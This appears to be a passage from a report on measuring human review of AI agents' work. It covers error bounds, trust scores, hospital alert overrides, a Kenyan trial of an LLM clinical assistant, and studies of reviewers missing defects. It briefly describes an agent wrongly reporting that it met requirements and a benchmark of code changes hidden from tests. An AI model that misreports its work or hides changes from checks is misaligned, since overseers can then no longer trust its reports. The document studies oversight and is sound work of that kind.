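*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors to check the people who oversee agents, because a fall in disagreement may mean that reviewers have stopped looking. If tired reviewers become half as likely to reject any draft, *s* falls to 0.20 and *f* to 0.005. The rejection rate drops from 3% to 1.5%, although the agent has not improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results in performance evaluations.

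### When reviewers reject nothing

Suppose reviewers accept 300 drafts in a row. If the true rejection rate were *r*, the chance of this would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 1%. Rates above 1% are therefore unlikely. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the event rate after zero events in *n* cases is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

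The 1% limit applies to rejections. If the sensitivity *s* is 0.40 and *f* is zero, then *r* = *es*, and the limit on the error rate is 1% / 0.40, or 2.5%. If *s* is 0.28, the limit is 3.6%. Setting *f* to zero is the cautious choice, because if some rejections were false, the same 1% would imply a lower error rate.

If a check's sensitivity could be zero, its results put no useful upper limit on the true error rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to 13%. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the automated judge's quality scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that zero failures from such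 a gate can't bound the true defect rate without independent human data. When human reviewers find no errors, that result is equally hard to interpret if nobody has measured how many they miss.

An upper limit also shouldn't replace an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits out of caution can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a new agent with no rejections in 30 drafts has an upper limit of 10%. A shop that compared this limit with the older agent's observed rate of 3% would prefer the older agent, even though reviewers had never rejected the new one's work.

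### When only some work gets a review

Many organisations review risky work more often than routine work, which distorts the totals. Suppose the refund agent has a busier month:

| | Drafts | Reviewed | Rejected | Drafts each review stands for | Estimated rejections if people reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Routine | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 2,100 | 200 | 9 | | 28 |

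Dividing 9 by 200 gives a rejection rate of 4.5%, but risky drafts make up half of the reviews and less than 5% of the work. Weighting the reviews to correct for this gives 28 out of 2,100, or about 1.3%. The weighted rate depends heavily on the one rejection of a routine draft. It would have been 0.4% with no routine rejections and 2.3% with two.

Edwards and colleagues weight first and then correct for misclassification. With *s* at 0.40 and *f* at 0.01, the weighted rate becomes an error rate of about 0.9%. All of those errors are in the risky group, because the rejection rate for routine drafts, one in 100, is what false rejections alone would produce. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate in both groups. If they read risky drafts more carefully, each group needs its own *s* and *f*.

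The weights are valid only if the shop picks the routine drafts at random. If reviewers choose the ones that look odd, a weight of 20 is too high for the faults they find. The shop should therefore add two fields to each record, for why the draft was reviewed and how likely it was to be picked.

### A trust score

Some systems condense an agent's record into a single number that helps people decide how far to rely on it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed one for online marketplaces. In terms of verdicts, it is

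trust = (accepts + 1) / (accepts + rejects + 2)

The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible acceptance rate is. Before any verdicts, the curve is flat and the score is 0.5. With verdicts, the score is the number of accepts plus one, divided by the total number of verdicts plus two. Seven accepts and one reject give 8/10, or 0.8. Three accepts and no rejects give 4/5, also 0.8, because the added one and two keep a short perfect record from scoring 1.

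Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback to be partly positive. A partly satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to each side, which seems a natural way to count a qualified draft. For the 400 refunds, the options are:

| Each qualified draft counts as | Accepts | Rejects | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accept | 388 | 12 | 0.968 |
| Half of each | 368 | 32 | 0.918 |
| A reject | 348 | 52 | 0.868 |

If the shop stops reviewing agents that score above 0.90, whether this agent qualifies depends only on the counting rule. The shop should choose the rule before anyone sees the score.

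Reviewers' mistakes also bias the score. It estimates how likely reviewers are to accept the next draft, but the corrected error rate of 5.1% implies that only 94.9% of drafts are sound. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to feedback from people with a poor reputation, and a shop could do the same with reviewers who miss many planted faults. Giving their verdicts less weight makes the score less certain but doesn't remove the bias, because the weighted verdicts still include too many accepts.

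### Old records and new models

An agent's behaviour can change, so old verdicts may deserve less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing totals by a forgetting factor each time a new verdict arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the total weight of all verdicts levels off at 100, so even a flawless agent can't score above 101/102. With a factor of 0.9, the weight levels off at 10 and the highest possible score is 11/12. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses the beta score for language-model agents that negotiate with each other, and its scores are also limited to between 1/12 and 11/12.

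Under this method, an idle agent keeps its score. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) instead moves an idle agent's score back towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days. A score of 0.968 would fall to 0.734 after 30 idle days and 0.559 after 90. But software doesn't get worse from disuse, so it makes more sense to check whether something else has changed, such as the shop's prices or its return policy.

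A new model behind the agent is a bigger change, and gradual forgetting adjusts to it too slowly. Suppose the old model had a long record with 3% rejections, and reviewers reject 4 of the new model's first 20 drafts. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the score is still about 0.93. Counting only the new model's drafts gives 17/22, or 0.77. The shop should reset the score and go back to full review until the new model has built up a record. To do this, it must know which model version produced each draft, which the trace should record. New instructions or tools can change an agent's behaviour just as much and may also call for a reset.

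### Rare and expensive actions

A high overall score can hide poor performance on one kind of task. Suppose five of the 400 refunds were for more than $1,000, and reviewers accepted three and rejected two. The overall score is still 0.968 if qualified drafts count as accepts, but the score for large refunds alone is 4/7, or 0.57. Several recent designs separate scores for this reason. Jlassi and colleagues never carry trust from one domain to another, so an agent with a good record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes context-dependent reputations for agents that write and review software, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests signed credentials for particular kinds of work.

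Separate scores leave less evidence behind each one. For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues therefore use the lower end of the Wilson interval instead of the average:

lower bound = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of accepts among *n* verdicts, and *z* is 1.96. The bound is 0.95 for 388 accepts out of 400, 0.44 for three out of three and 0.23 for the large refunds.

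Some actions are too rare for an agent to build up enough evidence that they no longer need checking. Suppose a wrong payment would cost $50,000 and a human check costs $5. If reviewers catch 40% of faults, checking saves the shop more than it costs unless the agent's error rate is below 1 in 4,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take 30,000 reviews without a rejection. An agent that makes ten such payments a year will never reach that number, so the shop should keep checking them whatever the agent's trust score.

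People can also exploit a good reputation deliberately. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. Jøsang and Ismail allow expensive transactions to be given more weight, but this helps only once the record contains some. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents that have earned little trust, and minimal intervention for those with a high reputation. The eBay case is a good reason to keep the caps for trusted agents too.

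## Coded reasons and free comments on hospital alerts

A trust score can be calculated from verdicts alone, but fixing an agent also requires knowing why reviewers rejected its work. Hospitals have collected similar reasons for about two decades. Their ordering software warns clinicians about dangers such as harmful drug interactions. Clinicians who override an alert by going ahead anyway are in effect rejecting the computer's advice, and many systems then prompt them to choose a reason from a list, write a comment, or do both.

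Most of these alerts come from fixed rules and involve no AI. A typical rule shows a warning whenever a patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has a potassium level below 3.0. Hospital alerts therefore provide weak evidence about how AI agents fail, but strong evidence about how busy experts fill in reason fields, which they have done millions of times.

### From alert to reason

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied one such system at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software uses about 5,000 rules to check it against the patient's other drugs. If the combination is life-threatening, the doctor has to stop one of the drugs. If the risk is minor, a notice appears without interrupting the order. If the combination is likely to cause serious injury but is not life-threatening,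 the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

To override an alert, the doctor must choose one of five reasons: the doctor will monitor the patient, the doctor will adjust the dose, the patient has taken both drugs before without trouble, there is no good alternative, or "other". The "other" option has a text field, which the doctor should fill in but can leave empty. Like the record of a rejected refund, the override record has a reason code and a comment.

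*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists four purposes for asking doctors why they override an alert. A reason can document that the doctor knew about the risk, in case of a malpractice claim, and it can save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to justify an override might make the doctor reconsider. Finally, the reasons can show the hospital which alerts to improve, though a code that documents the doctor's awareness can be useless for this.

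### What the codes recorded

Slight and colleagues compared the codes with patients' charts. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They considered 338 of these appropriate after a first screening, and a pharmacist then read the charts for those 338 to see whether the prescribers had done what they said they would.

| Reason chosen | Times chosen | What the charts showed |
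|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | Of 121 appropriate overrides, 43 led to the monitoring |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | Of 35 appropriate overrides, 21 led to the adjustment or to suitable monitoring |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | In 63 cases, enough time had passed to tell |
| Other, without text | 80 | In 70 cases, the notes contained a possible reason |
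| Other, with text | 18 | Six comments cited another clinician's recommendation |
| No reasonable alternatives, or several reasons | 18 | No separate result |

Doctors kept only 35.5% of their promises to monitor. The sample came from those who overrode alerts most often, so other doctors may have been more reliable. Still, the code records what a doctor intended when they clicked. In the systems that Wright and colleagues studied, choosing "will monitor" didn't order a test, so the doctor had to remember to order one separately.

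Qualified verdicts on an agent's work can leave the same gap. If a reviewer accepts a refund on condition that the warehouse confirms the parcel, the verdict shows that the reviewer set a condition. The shop needs a second record to show that someone checked whether it was met.

A coded reason can also be accurate without explaining why an alert was overridden. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the reasons for 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. The most common, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Another 37.7% had the menu option "no overridden reason selected". Several other options, such as "pharmacist clinical judgement", identify who decided but not why.

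The doctors had good reason to be impatient with the alerts. About 80% concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once. Two reviewers judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 43% when the alert was about a new drug allergy. No one can identify the dangerous overrides from a code like "physician approved override".

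Hospitals differ in which reasons they offer. Across ten American sites in 2016, Wright and colleagues found 177 different reasons, on lists of between 3 and 100 options. Half of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, because many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert. For example, a doctor overriding an interaction alert might be offered "patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, or in about 4% of the overrides that had a reason.

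To compare the sites, the researchers sorted the reasons into twelve categories. Three of these covered 78% of the overrides with a reason: the doctor would monitor the patient, considered the interaction insignificant, or thought the benefit outweighed the risk. But two thirds of all the reasons came from one site, and only five of the ten sites offered any version of "will monitor". Doctors at the other five who planned to monitor had to choose another reason or none, so a low count can mean that a reason is rare or that it isn't on the list.

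A list of coded reasons can leave out a whole kind of reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode the alert 742 times out of 1,243, and in 661 of those cases they chose a reason that described their next step, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. Apart from "other", none of the reported reasons let a doctor say that the recommendation was wrong. Some doctors said so in the 98 written comments, and others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another physician was responsible.

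### The cost of a forced reason

Making the reason field mandatory does not ensure that prescribers give a reason. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, examined 291,890 overrides at medical centres for American veterans, where prescribers had to give a reason for overriding a critical alert. In 53% of those cases the response was "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders.

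Two of the ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues required a reason for overriding an alert, and every override there had one. At the other sites, the share of overrides with a reason ranged from 8% to 82%. But complete records aren't necessarily accurate. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users typed a space or random characters to get past a mandatory text field, and they suspect that many people given a list choose the top item or a random one.

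Doctors at the Saudi hospitals treated the text field in much the same way. After they chose from the menu, a prompt asked them for a written reason. They entered text for 13,461 overrides, about 0.3% of the total, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Microsoft estimates that choosing a rejection reason from its own dropdown takes three seconds. At that rate, clinicians at the two hospitals would have spent about 3,500 hours on the menu in two and a half years, most of it on choices that gave no reason.

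Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing "no reason selected" from the menu. This would raise the share of overrides with a reason, but probably not the number of useful ones, because a doctor in a hurry could choose "physician approved override" just as quickly. It might even make the data worse, since an analyst can see that a blank is missing information but can't recognise a code chosen at random. Alsaidan and colleagues also suggest different options for each type of alert, which is more promising. Wright and colleagues likewise recommend short lists specific to each interaction, and would let doctors add a comment.

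Requiring a reason could also bias reviewers' verdicts on an AI agent's drafts. Clinicians override about nine in ten alerts, so the reason field slows down their usual response. Reviewers of a good agent, by contrast, accept most of its drafts. If only rejected and qualified drafts need a reason, as in the refund schema, accepting is the fastest way through the queue, and a tired reviewer is more likely to let a doubtful draft pass. The shop could add a "reason to follow" code so that the reviewer can stop the payment at once and explain why later in a second record.

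### Faults found through angry comments

Comments have been more useful for repairing the alerts themselves. A student researcher reading through overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed that some comments sounded very frustrated. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then studied these comments systematically in *Cranky comments*.

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and investigated the complaints using patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once contrary to its stated logic. It counted as improvable if it did not account for important information in the chart. A second reviewer checked the findings.

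The researchers found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones. Together these made up 62.5% of the rules they examined and 26.6% of all active rules. The 26.6% is a lower bound, because they didn't examine the 162 rules with few or no comments. One wrong alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so these percentages don't measure the share of alerts that were wrong.

One of the broken rules warned that patients on digoxin had low potassium or no recent test. A user objected, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The rule fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for example "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. One user commented, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The rule didn't check how patients took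 the drug, and those who use it as eye drops don't need the test. Excluding them made the rule more accurate but didn't significantly reduce the number of alerts.

There were 36,369 comments on the 120 rules, so Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones, broken or improvable, at the top:

- The first method divided the number of comments on a rule by the number of alerts, in case faulty rules attract more comments.
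- The second used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance, and ranked rules by the share of their comments that matched.
- The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words are typical of each class of text. A reviewer labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. The program learned from these and labelled the rest, and the researchers ranked each rule by the share of its comments that it flagged.

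| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 8 | 0.487 |
| Cranky word list | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Since most of the 120 rules were faulty, even a random order would put about twelve faulty rules in the top 20.

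Counting comments was therefore useless, perhaps because clinicians also use the comment field to document ordinary decisions. The wording was much more informative. The classifier did only slightly better than the word list and took far more work, so the hospital dropped it. Comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read them all. A daily email now lists the previous day's comments and highlights the cranky ones.

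The study doesn't show that comments are better than codes for finding faults, because it didn't test codes. The rankings may also look better than they are, since a rule could count as faulty only if the reviewer had found a fault through its comments.

### Ratings and comments at two health systems

Partners, now called Mass General Brigham, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center later added a second way to give feedback, alongside the override comment. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. Every alert shows a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opens a window where the user can write to the team that maintains the alerts. The link identifies the alert and the patient, so the user doesn't have to.

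Between January 2019 and June 2022, the two health systems showed about 47 million alerts, excluding medication warnings. Clinicians left 623,270 override comments but only 2,639 comments through the faces, or about one for every 18,000 alerts. Rubins and colleagues consider the rarer comments more useful on average, because users who click a link labelled "feedback" usually want something changed. They sorted 100 comments from each source but give only combined results, so this claim is hard to check. Of the 200 comments, 22% explained a clinical exception, 19% said that the alert had fired wrongly and 14% said that it had reached the wrong person.

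The faces were especially useful for alerting the team to errors quickly. One site was developing an alert for anaesthetists about patients on monoamine oxidase inhibitors, drugs that can interact dangerously with anaesthesia. To make it easier to screenshot the alert for a guide, someone changed the rule so that it fired for every patient over 18, and the change went live by accident. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then, the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day since. Reports made to the help desk took longer to reach the team.

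Software that detects sudden jumps in the number of alerts might have caught that error as well. It would probably have missed a fault in another alert, which warned anaesthetists if a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours. One user overrode it with the comment that the patient "already received beta blocker". The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker that was missing from the alert's list of drugs. When the team added it, the number of alerts fell by 97%. Carvedilol had also caused one of the faults in the earlier Partners study, where users wrote comments like "On carvedilol!!!!!!!".

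With coded reasons, a hospital can count how often clinicians call an alert inaccurate, compare it with other alerts and see whether a repair helped. But whoever writes the list of codes can include only the problems they expect. Nobody would have added a code for "carvedilol missing from drug list", because anyone who knew about the problem would have fixed the alert. The comment let a user report this unforeseen fault.

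A comment may still need interpretation. Users of eight new sepsis alerts kept writing that their patients were not septic. The team decided that the main problem was a lack of explanation, and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each warning. The alerts appeared as often as before, and the only evidence of improvement is anecdotal. A user at a small hospital wrote that an alert about patients without a "primary team" was unhelpful. The alert team could contact the user only because the feedback included the user's name. They learned that the hospital didn't assign primary teams, and turned the alert off there.

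At Mass General Brigham, users can rate an alert by clicking a face without writing anything, and about two thirds of the 6,028 ratings have no text. The team doesn't investigate these because, as Rubins and colleagues explain, a frown alone can't show whether the user disliked the alert or the whole records system. Counting them could still be useful, for example to see whether frowns increase after a change. But there were fewer than five per alert over more than three years, which is too few to show much.

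The Mass General Brigham team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, or roughly eight seconds per comment, and up to another half hour on closer review. Some users mistakenly typed their passwords into the open text field, so the team built a filter. Others wrote instructions such as "please discuss with patient", apparently expecting someone to act on them, but only the alert team received them, on the following day.

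Clinicians may also stop giving explanations if nothing changes. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one clinician asks whether sepsis alerts could stop appearing for patients whose normally low blood pressure is already documented in their notes. Rubins and colleagues try to answer everyone who sends feedback through the faces, and report that users are often grateful.

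### Sorting comments with language models

Language models could reduce the number of comments people have to read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether generative AI could summarise a year of alert comments at Vanderbilt. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 778 comments from Stanford Hospital into codes. The Stanford alert appeared when a predictive score suggested that a patient was getting worse. Doctors and nurses then met to assess the patient. They recorded the reasons for the decline and their response by ticking boxes or writing under "other", so not all the comments explain overrides.

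The researchers discarded 153 comments as uninformative. After further checks, GPT-5 sorted the remaining 560 into categories written by clinicians, and the researchers measured its agreement with a human coder using kappa. With a bare instruction, kappa on a test sample was 0.67 for reasons and 0.42 for responses. It rose to 0.75 and 0.73 when the instruction described the setting and told the model to act as an expert in coding such comments. The researchers then reviewed disagreements on a fifth of the comments with the model. On the full set, kappa was 0.76 for reasons and 0.78 for responses. Agreement on new comments might be lower, because the full set included comments used in tuning.

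When the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them in as text, kappa dropped from 0.6–0.7 to 0.2–0.4. A hospital that changed its upload method midyear could see its most common reasons change even if clinicians kept writing the same things.

About two in five comments on the team's response fitted none of the clinicians' categories. The model proposed new categories for these comments, which closely resembled those that human coders created. This makes it practical to collect text first and create codes later. The shop that split "incorrect calculation" into two codes could have a model reread June's comments and sort them under the new list, though no model can recover a reason from text such as "CCCC". The shop should store the model's label as a separate record with the model as its source, since the label is a guess about what the reviewer meant.

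### What carries over to AI agents

The findings about how people behave should carry over best to reviewing AI agents' work. Reviewers of refund drafts are as likely as doctors to click past a long or vague list when it interrupts their work. Professional translation reviewers and others whose main task is to label errors may use a detailed list more carefully.

The findings about repairs apply less well to AI agents. A rule that omits carvedilol is wrong about every patient who takes it, so one comment can expose the whole fault and one edit can remove it. An agent built on a language model may apply a discount correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. The shop can learn what went wrong from a comment on Tuesday's draft, but it needs many coded verdicts to learn how often the error happens and whether new instructions have helped. Codes therefore matter more for agents than for rule-based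 alerts, and comments matter at least as much.

Overrides can also mislead a system that learns from them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training clinical AI on clinicians' decisions to accept, modify or reject its recommendations. They divide overrides into five types:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | They know something that isn't in the record | The information the system receives |
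| Judgment | They have the same information and disagree | The recommendation |
| Workflow | They agree but lack time or staff | Nothing: leave it out of the training data |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | They lack the skill or confidence to carry it out | Support for the clinician |

Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors override advice to start a heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that treated every override as disagreement with the advice would learn to stop recommending a drug that works. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) raises the related concern that models trained on clinicians' responses to alerts may perpetuate poor decisions.

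Singh and colleagues base the framework on their work at Altitude, a company with a live deployment in chronic care, but they have not yet published a test of the framework's predictions. Applying it would be hard because clinicians don't label their overrides by type. A reason list could include most of the five types, but few doctors would select "I don't know how to do this". The system would have to infer that reason from patterns, such as a doctor referring every patient of a certain kind to a specialist.

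## How well human verdicts track AI errors

When a clinician overrides an AI system, either may be wrong, and someone else has to judge both the advice and the response to find out which. A panel of Kenyan doctors did this for 1,000 alerts from a language-model assistant, and the clinicians' responses were a poor indicator of the quality of the advice.

### A clinic trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the assistant at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

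While an officer wrote up a consultation, GPT-4o, now an old model, checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. Red meant a critical concern. The officer could accept, modify or ignore the advice.

Officers with the assistant recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients did not fare significantly better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the assistant, but chance could explain the difference.

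The panel, six family physicians, then reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Question | Panel's answer | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 494 |
| | Mostly | 424 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully | 195 |
| | Partly | 573 |
| | Not at all | 232 |
| Was the officer's decision justified? | Yes | 284 |
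| | No | 716 |

If the clinics had counted every ignored alert as bad advice, they would have put the error rate at 23.2%, whereas the panel found only 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate. Even if officers ignored all 42 pieces of bad advice, they also ignored at least 190 alerts with acceptable advice, so at least four in five ignored alerts would have been wrongly counted as bad advice. Counting partly followed advice as bad too would raise the apparent error rate to 80.5%.

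Bad advice can't explain most of the unjustified decisions either. Only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions were responses to sound advice. Officers fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those cases, and in the other 439 or more they departed from it without a good reason that the panel could see.

These figures have two limits. The panel looked only at red alerts, which GPT-4o raised for apparent serious mistakes in the notes, so the results don't describe its advice in general. Reviewers also had to reconstruct the officers' verdicts afterwards, because the officers never clicked "accept" or "reject", and they may have missed reasons that the officers didn't write down. For example, an officer who skipped a recommended test may have known that the patient couldn't pay for it. Recording a verdict and a reason during the consultation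 would have helped the panel tell such cases from oversights.

An earlier review of the same clinics found officers making the opposite mistake, accepting advice they should have rejected. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 records, most often for an inappropriate drug, and rated 37 of them as major safety concerns. Officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, so harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases. Follow-up found that no patients were harmed as a result.

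Officers did not act on the other 48 harmful recommendations. Counting all 48 as caught errors gives a reviewer sensitivity of 42%, which is probably too high. Officers may have spotted the danger in some of these cases, but in others they were probably ignoring the assistant altogether, since they changed nothing in response to it in 62% of all consultations.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers in a laboratory also miss errors, though they have fewer distractions than clinical officers with patients waiting. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, an obvious defect made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, a silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers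 had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the problem. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence on those tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. A confidence field in a feedback record would therefore have done little to identify the bad approvals.

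Nor was the problem a failure to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as running the code or questioning the agent. The researchers traced what happened next:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The check addressed a specific requirement | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
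| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest loss came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. If a record contains only "tests run", a reader can't tell these checks from the refund test. If the reviewer also saved the input and the result, a colleague could see what the check had covered and perhaps notice a defect in output the reviewer had misread.

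Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had caught the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 compared with 3.49), but these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people used the scale differently. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate a missed defect.

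Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more of them. An organisation choosing reviewers should probably give more weight to how well they know the work than to how often they use AI agents.

Seeing the agent fail may also briefly make people more careful. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

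The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects, because the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A company can't assume that its own reviewers would catch the same share, so it needs to test them with planted defects.

### Evidence beside the verdict

If reviewers approve bad work because they look in the wrong place, better evidence might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

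In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The trace showed each step the agent took, but participants found it long and repetitive.

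The second study replaced the full trace with one of three summaries, though participants could still open the original. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's steps, which can be sensible even when the agent reads the wrong price.

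For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each checklist item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
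| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections with the new interface, since participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. With the new interface, they were also more confident about the errors they missed. One likely cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

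Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, take a different approach, in which a second language model looks through the agent's work for decisions that the user should check. Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- In one part, the researchers delete requirements from a software project's instructions. The monitoring model has to spot choices in the code that the instructions no longer settle.
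- In another, they change five behaviours in each project without making the existing tests fail. The monitor has to find the changes.
- The last part uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that drew the objection, and the evidence for it.

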